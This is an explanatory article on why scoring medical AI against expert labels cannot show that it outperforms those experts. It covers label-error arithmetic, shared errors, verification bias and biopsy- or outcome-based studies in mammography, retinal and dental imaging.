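# How to verify that AI outperforms experts when expert judgment is the reference standard

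## What a reference standard is, and why expert labels cannot show that AI is better

Researchers measure the accuracy of a diagnostic test by comparing its results with a reference standard, which is another method they trust to show which patients have the disease. In studies of medical AI, the reference standard is often expert judgment. For example, a radiologist reads each scan, and the researchers count the AI as right when it gives the same answer. This is a workable way to find out whether an AI comes close to experts, but it cannot show that the AI is better than they are.

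Suppose an AI flags a spot on a woman's mammogram. The radiologist who supplies the study's label for that image sees nothing wrong, so the researchers record a false positive. A year later, the woman's doctors find a tumour where the AI had pointed. If the tumour was already there at the time of the scan, the AI was right and the radiologist was wrong, but the researchers could not have discovered this from the study's data.

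### The basic terms

The vocabulary comes from the study of medical tests. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic accuracy, defines the reference standard as the best available method for telling whether a person has the target condition, which is the disease or state that the test should detect. The index test is the test under evaluation, which here means the AI or the expert compared with it. A gold standard, in this usage, would be a reference standard that is never wrong. Machine-learning papers call the result of the reference standard the "ground truth", although most labels are less certain than that name implies.

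Two figures summarise how an index test performs. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Both are calculated from a two-by-two table, shown here with invented numbers for 1,000 mammograms.

| | Reference standard: cancer | Reference standard: no cancer |
|---|---|---|
| AI flags the scan | 45 | 38 (false positives) |
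| AI clears the scan | 5 (false negatives) | 912 |
| Total | 50 | 950 |

The AI's sensitivity is 45 out of 50, or 90%, and its specificity is 912 out of 950, or 96%. The AI's answer determines only which row a scan falls in, while the reference standard determines the column. The woman in the example above is counted as one of the 38 false positives.

### The expert who supplies the labels always scores 100%

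Scoring the radiologist who labelled the scans with the same table gives her a sensitivity and specificity of 100%. A scan counts as cancer if she flagged it and as cancer-free if she cleared it, so she would have no false positives or false negatives even if she had labelled the scans by tossing a coin.

The AI is marked wrong whenever its answer differs from hers. It can at best tie with her, and only by repeating all her answers, including her mistakes. If the 50 cancers she identified were all real and 10 of the AI's 38 "false positives" were cancers she had missed, the AI found 55 of 60 cancers and she found 50, but she still scores higher in the table.

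Many studies avoid the crudest version of this problem by scoring a different set of experts from those who made the labels. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) uses a well-known example, the test set of CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford. Five radiologists labelled its 500 images, and three others read them as competitors. An AI can beat the three, but a win shows only that it agreed with the five more often than they did. The AI may have seen things the three overlooked, or it may have learned where radiologists like the five draw the line between a faint shadow and a finding, which is easy for a model trained on labels from similar readers. Where the five were wrong, a competitor who read the image correctly is marked wrong. Independent experts also scored lower where the labels were uncertain, so part of the human "error rate" in such a study reflects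 the difficulty of the images.

Careful procedure doesn't remove the difficulty. In *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Dental Expertise in Diagnosing Periapical Pathosis*, a study of ChatGPT-5 on dental X-rays, three specialist radiologists supplied the reference standard. They read the images in random order without seeing the AI's output or each other's answers, then discussed the cases on which they differed and took a majority vote if they still disagreed. These precautions kept the AI from influencing the labels, but they didn't give the radiologists any information about the teeth beyond what was on the X-rays.

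In games such as chess, the rules determine who has won, and no expert has to approve the moves. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, an odd-looking move hurt its chances only if the move was bad. Had judges instead marked each move by whether Kasparov would have played it, Deep Blue could not have outscored him. Burden (2024) notes in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that a program might defeat a world champion and then lose to an amateur, and that it is not obvious whether to call such a program good at chess. This raises doubts about how far a result generalises, but each game still ends in an undisputed win, loss or draw. A study that relies on expert labels has no such undisputed result for each patient.

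### Accuracy and agreement

A study that compares AI with expert labels measures agreement, the rate at which the two judgments match, not accuracy, which is the rate at which a judgment matches the patient's actual condition. *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* states that investigators in diagnostic research can rarely determine the target condition with certainty, so a study can measure only how well the index test and the reference standard agree.

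Strictly speaking, this applies to biopsy too, but a match between a radiologist and a pathologist is good evidence that both are right, because the pathologist examines tissue that the radiologist never saw. Agreement between two readings of one scan is weaker evidence, because the scan may have misled both readers or not shown the disease at all. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) states that 94% accuracy against labels based on such readings doesn't mean that the model's outputs correspond to clinical reality 94% of the time.

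Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, show how much agreement with experts can differ from accuracy. They reanalyzed HealthBench, a benchmark in which clinicians write the criteria for judging language models' answers to health questions. GPT-4.1 grades the answers, and the benchmark's developers concluded that it agrees with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with each other. Kaul and Khurshid took the 5,105 cases in which GPT-4.1 and two clinicians had all graded whether an answer was free of factual errors. All three gave the same verdict in 3,380 cases, or 66.2%. If those shared verdicts were correct, GPT-4.1's accuracy could be anywhere from 66.2%, if it was wrong in all the remaining cases, to 100%, if it was right in all of them. The clinicians' accuracy would be about 88% in the first case and 78.5% in the second. The agreement data cannot show where in this range GPT-4.1's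 accuracy lies. Even the assumption that the shared verdicts were correct is generous, since three graders can make the same mistake.

Changing the experts can also change a study's conclusion. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) scored the same answers against two sets of labels. The answers came from 51 Hungarian high-school students who looked for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without help from a deliberately imperfect AI. Against the public image collection's labels, AI help raised accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, a statistically significant gain. One radiologist and two trainees then regraded the images and judged 23 of them indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not statistically significant.

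The AI had learned from labels in the same collection. Under the old scoring, students gained a point for repeating an AI mistake that was also in the labels, and lost one for noticing disease that both had missed. The new panel found disease in five knees that had been labelled healthy, and changed none from diseased to healthy. The new panel could still be wrong, since its members agreed only weakly with one another before they conferred. A real gain is also harder to detect with 27 images instead of 50. Baltay and colleagues describe their standard as a competing expert reference, and don't claim to have shown that it is better.

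Chen, Mermel and Liu (2021), in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation*, conclude from this distinction that a study with no accepted reference standard should report agreement with a "comparative method" instead of claiming accuracy, sensitivity and specificity. They accept as a reference standard either a gold standard on which the field widely agrees or, where none exists, a proxy that correlates highly with the clinical outcome. What qualifies depends on medical, laboratory and regulatory practice.

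Under that last condition, a profession may come to accept expert reading as the reference standard for some disease, and authors could then call their result sensitivity without breaking the rule. But the labelling experts would still score 100% against their own labels, so the result couldn't show that AI is better than they are.

Some researchers measure accuracy separately from agreement with experts. *Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Differentiating Ocular Surface Squamous Neoplasia*, a study of tumours on the surface of the eye, measured the AI's accuracy against pathology reports and its agreement with three specialists as a separate outcome. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* had only readers' answers to use as a reference, so it scored each of three readers against the shared answer of the other two. This avoids scoring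 readers against their own answers, but it discards every case on which the other two disagree, and those are likely to be the hard ones.

A critic objected that *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, a study of commercial AI for dog and cat X-rays, took the majority opinion of all the observers as the truth and counted the AI among them, so the AI's answers helped set the standard it was judged against.

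### How often studies rely on expert labels

*Systematic review of research design and reporting of imaging studies* (O'Shea, Sharkey and colleagues, 2021) covers 186 studies from 2016 to 2020 of AI for diagnosing cancer from radiological images. Half of them (93) used a standard the reviewers considered definitive, which was tissue examination, patient follow-up, a more definitive kind of scan, or some combination of these. The review doesn't break down what the other 93 relied on. Radiologists annotated images in 135 of the 186 studies, but annotation has uses other than setting the reference standard, such as outlining a tumour that a biopsy has already confirmed.

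Cancer is a favourable case because doctors biopsy suspected tumours anyway. In dentistry, Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, reviewed 44 studies of AI for detecting inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root. In 33 of them, the label was a person's reading of the same image the AI received, and in one more, the source of the label could not be determined. Two studies combined such a reading with other information. Only eight had an independent reference standard, and two of those used the later result of treatment, which tests a forecast rather than detection. The 44 studies come from a single search and may not represent the field. Still, the first two groups make up 34 of the 44, which is high for a disease that dentists can often check with a three-dimensional scan.

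Two results in the same review illustrate how much the choice of reference standard can affect measured accuracy. One evaluation of a commercial AI product, on 60 teeth, took its labels from two people reading the same X-rays and reported a sensitivity of 92.3%. Another evaluation of the same product family, on 339 teeth, used three-dimensional scans that two specialists had read blind, and found a sensitivity of 47.9%. The evaluations also differed in size, patients and design, so the reference standard may not explain the whole gap. Clinicians in the second evaluation reached 65.3%, higher than the AI. Because neither the clinicians nor the AI had supplied the labels, that evaluation could also have shown the AI to be better.

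Reporting rules help readers spot the problem to some extent. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) extends the STARD checklist to AI. According to the paraphrase of its 40 items that accompanies *AUDIT-AI*, a study of software for detecting AI-written text, authors must describe the reference standard in enough detail for others to repeat it, explain why they chose it, give its cut-offs or categories, and say which of these they fixed in advance. They must also state whether the people who applied it knew the AI's results. These requirements were already in the 2015 version of STARD. A new item requires authors to report who labelled the data, with what expertise and by what procedure.

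Such rules were clearly needed, because O'Shea and colleagues found that only 25% of the 186 cancer studies defined their reference standard and only 3% gave a reason for choosing it. But a study can satisfy every item on the reporting checklists even if its labels come from a second look at the same image. Alkhattab and Bokhary want the checklists to add an item on whether the label is independent of the index test.

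### Five ways around the problem

To show that an AI is better than experts, researchers need evidence beyond those experts' own opinions. A biopsy or another definitive test can provide it by examining the disease more directly than a scan does. Researchers can also wait for the patient's outcome, since a cancer that appears later may show who read the original scan correctly. When neither is possible, they can convene a panel of experts to settle each diagnosis, preferably with more information than the AI and its human competitors had. Statistical methods can also estimate accuracy without a known correct diagnosis by using the pattern of agreement among several imperfect tests. In a randomised trial, researchers don't have to decide who read each scan correctly, because they can randomly assign patients to care with or without the AI and compare their outcomes.

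## How errors in expert labels distort the comparison

Mistakes in expert labels can make an AI look worse or better than it is, depending largely on whether the AI and the experts go wrong on the same patients. If the AI's mistakes are unrelated to the experts' mistakes, some of its correct answers are counted as wrong. If it repeats the experts' mistakes, those wrong answers are counted as correct.

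### When the AI and the experts err independently

In a hypothetical study of 2,000 people, 200 have cancer. The experts who label the scans have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, so they find 180 of the cancers, miss 20, and wrongly label 90 of the 1,800 people without cancer as having it. The study therefore counts 270 people as having cancer, although a third of them do not have it.

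A perfect AI would flag only the 200 people with cancer. They include just 180 of the 270 people labelled as having cancer, so the AI's apparent sensitivity would be 66.7%. The AI would clear 1,710 of the 1,730 people labelled as cancer-free, for an apparent specificity of 98.8%.

The same arithmetic works for any test. Let p be the prevalence, Se and Sp the true sensitivity and specificity of the test, and SeR and SpR those of the reference standard. Then:

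Apparent sensitivity = [p·Se·SeR + (1−p)(1−Sp)(1−SpR)] / [p·SeR + (1−p)(1−SpR)]

Apparent specificity = [(1−p)·Sp·SpR + p(1−Se)(1−SeR)] / [(1−p)·SpR + p(1−SeR)]

In the first formula, the denominator is the share of people whom the reference labels as having the disease, rightly or wrongly. The numerator is the share whom both the test and the reference label as having it. It has two parts, one for sick people whom both label correctly and one for healthy people whom both label incorrectly. The second formula has the same structure, but for people whom the reference labels as healthy.

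Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derives both formulas, using counts of patients instead of prevalence. The formulas hold only if the two tests misclassify patients independently. Among people with cancer, the AI must be no more likely to miss a tumour that the experts missed than one they found. Among healthy people, it must be no more likely to raise a false alarm when the experts did than when they didn't. Sherwin considers this assumption reasonable if, for example, the two tests work by different mechanisms.

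The size of the distortion depends heavily on prevalence. With the same experts and the same perfect AI, apparent sensitivity would be 94.7% if half the people in the study had cancer, and 15.4% if only 1% did. When a disease is rare, healthy people so outnumber sick ones that even if experts raise few false alarms, most of the people they label as having cancer can be healthy.

*Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) shows this pattern in simulations of a language model that extracts labels from radiologists' reports. At 10% prevalence, a perfect diagnostic AI appeared about 53% sensitive when the labels had a specificity of 90%. (The abstract gives this figure for a specificity of 95%, but the formula gives 69% there.) For an AI that was truly 95% sensitive and specific, raising the labels' specificity from 90% to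 100% narrowed the range of possible apparent sensitivities by as much as 24 percentage points. The same improvement in the labels' sensitivity narrowed it by 6 points at most. False positives in the labels are therefore the greater concern when a disease is rare.

*Assessing Diagnostic Tests* considers studies in which experts interpret both the test and the reference unreliably. Measured accuracy is again too low, by an amount that depends on prevalence and on kappa, which measures how much experts agree beyond chance. The paper suggests having several experts read the same data so that the study can estimate kappa.

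### Small error rates are enough

McHugh, Snyder and Yager (2019), in *The effect of uncertainty in patient classification on diagnostic performance estimations*, simulated a trial with 100 sick and 100 healthy patients. They flipped 5% of the reference diagnoses at random without changing the test. The test's apparent sensitivity fell from 97.0% to 92.9%, and its apparent specificity from 85.0% to 79.4%. The area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a test scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one, appeared to fall from 0.977 to 0.940. Its distance from a perfect score of 1 therefore more than doubled, from 0.023 to 0.060.

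Errors in the reference diagnoses lower the measured performance of very good tests most. If a regulator required 99% sensitivity in a trial where 5% of the reference diagnoses were wrong, a perfect test would have a more than 99.999% chance of failing. If 10% were wrong, a perfect test's expected AUC would be only about 0.90. McHugh and colleagues argue that a test with an AUC of 0.89 in such a trial is statistically indistinguishable from a perfect one, and that researchers should report it that way.

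McHugh and colleagues also checked their simulations against a real trial of a blood test for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Three clinicians had independently diagnosed each of the 447 patients from case records. The test's AUC was 0.887 in the 290 patients on whom the three clinicians and the hospital investigators all agreed, 0.852 in the 410 with a majority diagnosis, and 0.818 when every patient was given a diagnosis, however doubtful. The researchers then flipped diagnoses among the 290 clear cases at the rates that the panel's disagreements implied. This lowered the AUC to 0.839 and 0.815, close to the trial's 0.852 and 0.818.

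They conclude that the test may have worked equally well in all three groups, and that uncertain diagnoses produced the decline. The match is good evidence that label errors can cause a drop of this size, but weaker evidence that they did here, because patients whose diagnoses experts disagree on may also be harder for the test to classify. The paper came partly from Immunexpress, which makes the test and had an interest in the explanation that favors it.

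### How a worse reader can come out ahead

If two readers both err independently of the reference, label errors shrink the difference between them but don't put the worse one ahead overall. A common overall measure is Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so a perfect test scores 1 and guesswork scores 0. The two formulas imply that a reader's apparent index is the true index multiplied by a number that depends only on the prevalence and the reference standard. In the example this number is 0.655 for every reader, so their order stays the same, apart from chance variation in a small study.

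Sensitivity alone is less trustworthy, because a reader who raises more false alarms will by chance flag more of the 90 healthy people whom the experts mislabelled as having cancer, and each of them counts as a cancer found.

When an expert being tested shares the labelling experts' errors, the ranking can be reversed on every measure. Suppose the example includes a second expert whose habits are much like theirs. She flags 90% of the people they labelled as having cancer, whether or not the label is right, and nobody else. She therefore finds 162 of the 200 cancers and raises 81 false alarms.

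| | True sensitivity | True specificity | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect AI | 100% | 100% | 66.7% | 98.8% |
| Second expert | 81% | 95.5% | 90% | 100% |

The AI is better on both measures, yet the study ranks the expert higher on both. Such a complete overlap is unrealistic, but experts do make some of the same mistakes. For instance, dense breast tissue can hide a tumour from any radiologist, and radiologists who trained together may have learned the same wrong rule about a harmless shadow.

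### When the AI has learned the experts' mistakes

An AI trained on expert labels can benefit from shared errors in the same way. It copies the experts' consistent mistakes, which then count as correct if similar experts also label the test images.

*The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers put the same systematic errors into the training and test labels. The models appeared to perform well even when 25% of the labels were wrong. This happens only when the errors follow a pattern. A model can learn that experts always dismiss a certain kind of shadow, but it can't predict a lapse of attention, so random errors in the test labels still lower its score.

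The knee X-ray study by Baltay and colleagues, in which students worked with an AI trained on labels from the same public collection, suggests that the undeserved credit builds up on ambiguous images. The students' apparent gain from the AI was concentrated on the 23 images that the new panel judged indeterminate. The gain was not significant when the researchers counted those images as either all healthy or all diseased. But the new panel also graded the knees as somewhat worse on average than the original readers had, so the two groups may have used different thresholds for disease.

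Shared errors also make tests that involve no AI look better than they are. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Storey, Huang and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with blood culture, the usual reference for typhoid. Culture almost never gives a false positive, but it finds only about half of infections. In the example, a new test truly detects 80% of infections. If its errors were independent of culture's, it would also appear 80% sensitive. With a moderate correlation of 0.4 between the two tests' results in infected people, it appears 96% sensitive. This could happen if both tests miss patients with few bacteria in their blood, since the patients culture identifies as having typhoid would then be the ones whose infections are easier to detect. The new test's specificity still comes out too low, because infections that it detects and culture misses are counted as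 false positives.

The AI's apparent sensitivity depends heavily on how much its errors overlap with those in the labels. In one setting that Chavoshi and colleagues simulated, 30% of patients have the disease, and sensitivity and specificity are both 90% for the labels and 80% for the AI. The AI appears 67.6% sensitive if its errors are independent of the labels', 61.8% with as little overlap as possible, and 91.2% with as much as possible. (The paper gives 81.6% for the upper limit, but that figure divides by the number of patients the AI flagged, whereas the paper's definition of sensitivity divides by the number labelled as diseased.) The error rates are the same in all three cases, so a reader who knew them exactly still couldn't tell whether the study had understated or overstated the AI's sensitivity.

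### Telling which distortion is likely

A study's methods usually indicate whether label errors make the AI look better or worse than it is. If the labels came from a biopsy or some other independent source, any errors in them probably make the AI look worse. If experts labelled the same images that the AI read, the AI and the experts are likely to share some errors, which can make the AI look better. This risk is greatest when the AI was also trained on labels from the same experts, the same hospital or the same public collection.

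The same reasoning applies to laboratory tests. Obesity can lower the blood level of PSA, a protein that doctors measure to look for prostate cancer. Two PSA tests will therefore tend to miss cancer in the same obese patients, and one will look more accurate than it is when researchers judge it against the other. A biopsy doesn't depend on PSA levels, so judging the test against biopsy results would reveal the error.

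Researchers can also detect shared errors from the results if they know roughly how often the labels are wrong. In the breast-screening example above, a test whose errors are independent of the label errors can have an apparent Youden's index of at most 0.655. The second expert's apparent index is 0.90, so either she shares the labelling experts' mistakes or the labels are much more accurate than the study assumed.

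Researchers can also rescore both the AI and the humans it is compared with, using labels from a different, more reliable source. The AI's score should fall relative to the humans' scores if it had copied the first experts' mistakes, and rise if its correct answers had been marked wrong.

### Where the experts disagree

Label errors are most common in cases that experts find hard, and *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* shows how experts can score little better than random guessers on such cases. It models each expert's answer as the toss of a biased coin. If three of five experts chose the majority answer, another expert has about a 60% chance of choosing it too, while someone who answers at random has a 50% chance. On 100 such cases, an expert's chance of scoring 80% or more is about 1 in 60,000. When all five experts agree, another expert should score close to 100%, while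 the guesser still scores 50%.

The CheXpert chest X-rays fit this model well. The three radiologists tested against the labels averaged 63% accuracy where the five labellers had split three to two, and 95% where they were unanimous. A single overall score mixes these groups and can hide an AI's weakness. The paper compares models by F1, a score that combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are correct. On finding tubes, pacemakers and other devices, Google's Gemini 3 scored 0.75 on the images split three to two, slightly above the radiologists' 0.72. On the 345 unanimous images, Gemini 3 scored 0.76 and the radiologists scored 0.98.

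For enlarged hearts, Gemini 3 scored 0.66 overall and the radiologists scored 0.68. On the 162 unanimous images, Gemini 3 scored 0.35 and the radiologists scored 0.70. This result is more striking than the one for devices, but the evidence for it is much weaker, because only about six of those images were labelled as showing an enlarged heart.

The paper advises researchers to collect several expert opinions per case when the experts' own scores are low, and to report results separately for each level of agreement. The results for each level should include the number of cases, the number of opinions per case and the share of positive labels. When a senior expert settles a disagreement, the paper treats that decision as one more opinion. The label remains uncertain because another senior expert might have decided the other way.

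Sorting cases by expert agreement is more useful for detecting an AI that is worse than experts than for verifying one that is better. Where experts agree, they already match the reference label almost perfectly, so an AI can hardly score higher. McHugh and colleagues point out that independent experts can all agree and still be wrong because the evidence misled them in the same way. Sorting by agreement reduces the effect of random disagreement but doesn't remove these shared mistakes.

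*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* analyzed about 200,000 mammograms but had no separate expert to compare with the AI. It simulated one by picking at random from the readings that had produced the label. Where those readings agreed, the simulated expert automatically scored 100%, so the large gap between it and the AI on those cases is weak evidence of how good the radiologists were.

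### Choosing a method

Better evidence than expert labels is often available, and the choice of method depends on how many patients that evidence covers. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviews 209 articles on evaluating tests without a complete gold standard and provides a flowchart for choosing a method. The table below follows the flowchart's main branches.

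| Is a definitive test available? | What else do researchers know? | Method |
|---|---|---|
| For everyone | Nothing more is needed | Score the AI and the experts against the definitive test |
| For some people | Why the others did not have it | Adjust for the missing results, or give the others a second reference test and allow for its errors |
| For no one | The error rates of an imperfect reference | Correct the apparent sensitivity and specificity |
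| For no one | No error rates, but an agreed rule for combining several tests | Use the combined result as the reference, leaving out the test under evaluation |
| For no one | Neither error rates nor an agreed rule | Convene an expert panel, or fit a latent class model, which estimates accuracy from the pattern of agreement among tests |

The table covers only accuracy, so it leaves out randomised trials. Waiting for patients' outcomes can change the answer in the first column, because a disease that no test could confirm on the day of the scan may become obvious later.

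The second row describes the usual situation in cancer studies, since doctors rarely biopsy people whose scans look normal. Simply leaving those people out causes verification bias, in which a test's result affects who receives the reference standard. The review found 51 statistical methods for dealing with missing results, but few had been used in clinical studies.

To correct for errors in expert labels, researchers can run the formulas in the third row backwards to recover the true figures, but the standard corrections assume that the AI's errors are independent of the experts' errors. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* found that these corrections perform poorly when the errors of the test and the reference are correlated. Such correlation is likely for an AI that learned from expert labels and reads the same images as the experts.

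## Using biopsy and other definitive tests

When a radiologist and an AI disagree about a mammogram, a biopsy can show who was right, because the pathologist examines the tissue itself. Either the radiologist or the AI can be wrong, so either can outscore the other. A scan from a better instrument can also settle the question, as long as neither of them has seen it.

Doctors don't give these tests to everyone. They mostly biopsy people who already look ill to them, which can bias the comparison in the doctors' favor.

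### Judging readings of a photograph by a better scan

Diabetes can make the macula, the part of the retina responsible for sharp central vision, swell with fluid. To decide whether to treat the swelling, doctors measure the retina's thickness with optical coherence tomography (OCT), a three-dimensional scan. OCT is too costly for many screening programmes, which use flat photographs instead. Thickness is hard to judge from these, so graders look for hard exudates, the fatty deposits that leaking blood vessels leave behind. But hard exudates are a poor guide to swelling. In one earlier study, only 42% of patients with them had swelling on OCT.

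*Predicting optical coherence tomography-derived diabetic macular edema grades from fundus photographs* (Varadarajan, Bavishi and colleagues, 2020) used optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans to judge both an AI and human experts. The researchers collected 7,072 photographs of diabetic patients' eyes from a hospital in Bangkok, and OCT scans of the same eyes. Two doctors measured the scans, and an eye counted as diseased if the centre of its retina was at least 250 micrometres thick. The researchers trained the AI on 6,039 photographs labelled this way. The AI and three American retinal specialists then graded the other 1,033 photographs without seeing the scans.

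| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 85% | 80% |
| Specialist 1 | 84% | 45% |
| Specialist 2 | 85% | 45% |
| Specialist 3 | 82% | 50% |

About 750 of the test eyes had no central swelling. At these rates, the AI would raise about 150 false alarms among them, and each specialist would raise between 375 and 415.

The comparison wasn't entirely even. The researchers set the AI's threshold to match the specialists' sensitivity, and the patients came from a specialist clinic, where disease is more common than in screening. The specialists were also applying a rule about exudates, while the AI had been trained on thousands of photographs paired with scans. The study shows that photographs contain information about thickness that the experts' rule doesn't use, but not whether specialists could learn to see it with the same training. The AI still had higher specificity than the graders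 on 990 American photographs taken with a different camera (91% against 79%, at a similar sensitivity).

*Deep learning to detect optical coherence tomography-derived diabetic macular edema* (Liu, Ali and colleagues, 2022), a later study, is stronger evidence because the researchers fixed the AI's thresholds before the test. They retrained the system on more than a million images and tested it on 3,060 eyes from Australia, India and Thailand. The AI had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 80%, against 70% and 59% for expert graders. The result varied by country. In Thailand, the AI found every swollen eye while the experts found 77%, but its specificity was lower than theirs (66% against 78%, a difference that could be due to chance). Google funded the study and employed many of the researchers.

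The review *Current Trends in AI and Eye Disease Diagnostics* gives much higher figures for photograph-reading AI, with a pooled sensitivity of 92.6% and a specificity of 91.1%. Differences in patients may explain the gap, but so could the labels, since an AI has an easier task if its labels come from graders who looked for exudates on the same photographs.

Even with a better instrument, someone has to decide what counts as disease. Liu and colleagues defined it in two ways, as a thickened retina and as visible fluid within the retina. Of the eyes that met at least one definition, only 20% to 66% met both. With its threshold chosen for high sensitivity, the AI detected all 37 eyes with central thickening in a separate British group but missed 9 of the 162 with central fluid.

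Newer systems read the OCT scan itself. According to Ophthalmology 360's *AI-OCT reduces false-positive referrals for diabetic macular edema*, a randomised trial published in June 2026 found a false-positive referral rate of 24.1% when such a system checked patients, compared with 69.1% under standard screening. All the patients had already been flagged from photographs, and standard screening referred them all, so its specificity was 0%. The trial is good evidence for adding an AI-read scan, but it doesn't compare the AI with an expert reading the same scan, a comparison that would need another reference standard.

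### Verification bias

Suppose 1,000 people take a test for a disease that only a biopsy can confirm. Doctors biopsy most of those who test positive and few of those who test negative.

| Test result | People | Biopsied | Disease | No disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 200 | 160 | 80 | 80 |
| Negative | 800 | 40 | 4 | 36 |

A researcher who counts only the biopsied people will find that the test flagged 80 of the 84 with the disease, a sensitivity of 95%. It was negative for 36 of the 116 without the disease, a specificity of 31%.

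Both figures are misleading because the biopsied group includes 80% of the people who tested positive and only 5% of those who tested negative. Most of the sick people the test missed were not biopsied, so they drop out of the calculation and the test's sensitivity looks too high. Most of the healthy people it correctly cleared drop out too, which makes its specificity look too low.

Researchers can use a second, weaker test for patients who didn't have the definitive one, but this may introduce a different error. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a superior test for positives and another for negatives makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. In its example, a study of lung scans for blood clots, only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had angiography, the definitive test. For the other 74, the researchers relied on whether signs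 of a clot appeared later.

The standard correction comes from Begg and Greenes, and Naaktgeboren, de Groot and colleagues (2016), in *Anticipating missing reference standard data when planning diagnostic accuracy studies*, explain when it works. It applies the disease rate among the biopsied people to everyone with the same test result:

- Half of the biopsied positives had the disease (80 of 160), so the correction assumes that 100 of all 200 positives have it and 100 don't.
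- A tenth of the biopsied negatives had it (4 of 40), so the correction assumes that 80 of all 800 negatives have it and 720 don't.

Corrected sensitivity = 100 / (100 + 80) = 56%

Corrected specificity = 720 / (720 + 100) = 88%

The test misses almost half the cases and raises fairly few false alarms, although it had seemed to catch nearly every case and raise many false alarms.

The correction assumes that the decision to biopsy depends only on the test result. Among people who tested negative, the 40 who had a biopsy must be as likely to be sick as the 760 who didn't. This fails if doctors biopsied some of the 40 because of a lump the doctors had felt. The 40 would then be more likely to be sick than the 760, and the corrected sensitivity would be too low. If the records show who had a lump, researchers can apply the correction separately to people with and without one. They can also use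 multiple imputation, which predicts the missing diagnoses several times from the patients' other data and averages the results. Neither method can adjust for reasons missing from the records.

Even when the assumption holds, the corrected figure can depend on a handful of people. Each biopsied negative in the example stands for 20 people. If the biopsies had found three missed cases instead of four, the corrected sensitivity would have been 63%; with none, it would have been 100%. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, found the same weakness in published work. One study of a cervical cancer test had reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, which a single missed case would have cut to 70%. The estimate from a study of heart scans was much more stable, because that study had found 32 missed cases.

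Cronin and Vickers also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which 10% received the definitive test. The true AUC was 0.75, but the corrected estimates mostly fell between 0.58 and 0.86. A study of 100 people who all received the definitive test would be about as precise.

### When biopsy follows the expert's suspicion

When AI is compared with experts, those experts or colleagues acting on their advice usually decide who gets a biopsy. Suppose 100 women in a screened group have cancer, and doctors biopsy only the women the radiologist flagged.

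| Who flagged the mammogram | Cancers | Biopsied? |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | Yes |
| Radiologist only | 10 | Yes |
| AI only | 20 | No |
| Neither | 10 | No |

The AI's true sensitivity is 80% and the radiologist's is 70%. But biopsies confirm only the 70 cancers that the radiologist flagged, so her apparent sensitivity is 100% and the AI's is 86%. The 20 cancers that only the AI found count as false alarms, which also lowers its apparent specificity.

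Statisticians have extended the Begg–Greenes method to several tests at once, as *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes for three screening tests. For an AI and a radiologist, the method would need the disease rate among biopsied women in each row of the table. The row for women flagged only by the AI has no rate because none of them were biopsied. Researchers could borrow the rate from women flagged only by the radiologist, but that would assume that both groups are equally likely to have the disease, which is part of what the study is meant to test.

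Naaktgeboren and colleagues suggest checking how much the results could change by counting all patients with missing diagnoses first as healthy and then as diseased. If the AI alone had flagged 200 women in this example, its sensitivity could be from 86% to 96% and the radiologist's from 26% to 100%, even if there were no cancers that both had missed, so either could be much more sensitive than the other.

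Doctors have to investigate at least some of the women whom only the AI flagged to narrow the range. To learn whether the AI or the radiologist finds more cancers, they don't have to biopsy the women whom neither flagged. If doctors investigated every flagged woman, they would confirm 80 cancers flagged by the AI and 70 flagged by the radiologist, and the cancers that both missed wouldn't change that ratio.

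Two Danish studies show this bias in real data. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* (Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues, 2023) tested a commercial AI from Lunit. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* (Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues, 2023) tested another commercial AI, Transpara. Each study used about 250,000 mammograms, with both drawing on the same region and the same four years, and compared the AI with the first of the two radiologists who had read each mammogram. In the results below, each AI's threshold was set to match the first reader's overall sensitivity, about 64%.

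| | Found by first reader | Found by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lunit study: 1,475 screen-detected cancers | 1,252 | 1,166 |
| Lunit study: 558 interval cancers | 39 | 126 |
| Transpara study: 1,479 screen-detected cancers | 1,262 | 1,162 |
| Transpara study: 562 interval cancers | 39 | 139 |

Screen-detected cancers are those that doctors found after radiologists recalled a woman, so the radiologists' lead on them is partly a result of how the cancers were found. Interval cancers were diagnosed after screening had cleared the woman, and both AIs flagged more than three times as many of these as the first reader did. Both research teams acknowledge that nobody followed up the women whom only the AI had flagged, and that the reference standard probably favoured the radiologists. When the teams also counted cancers diagnosed at the next screen or up to seven years later, both AIs were more sensitive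 than the first reader.

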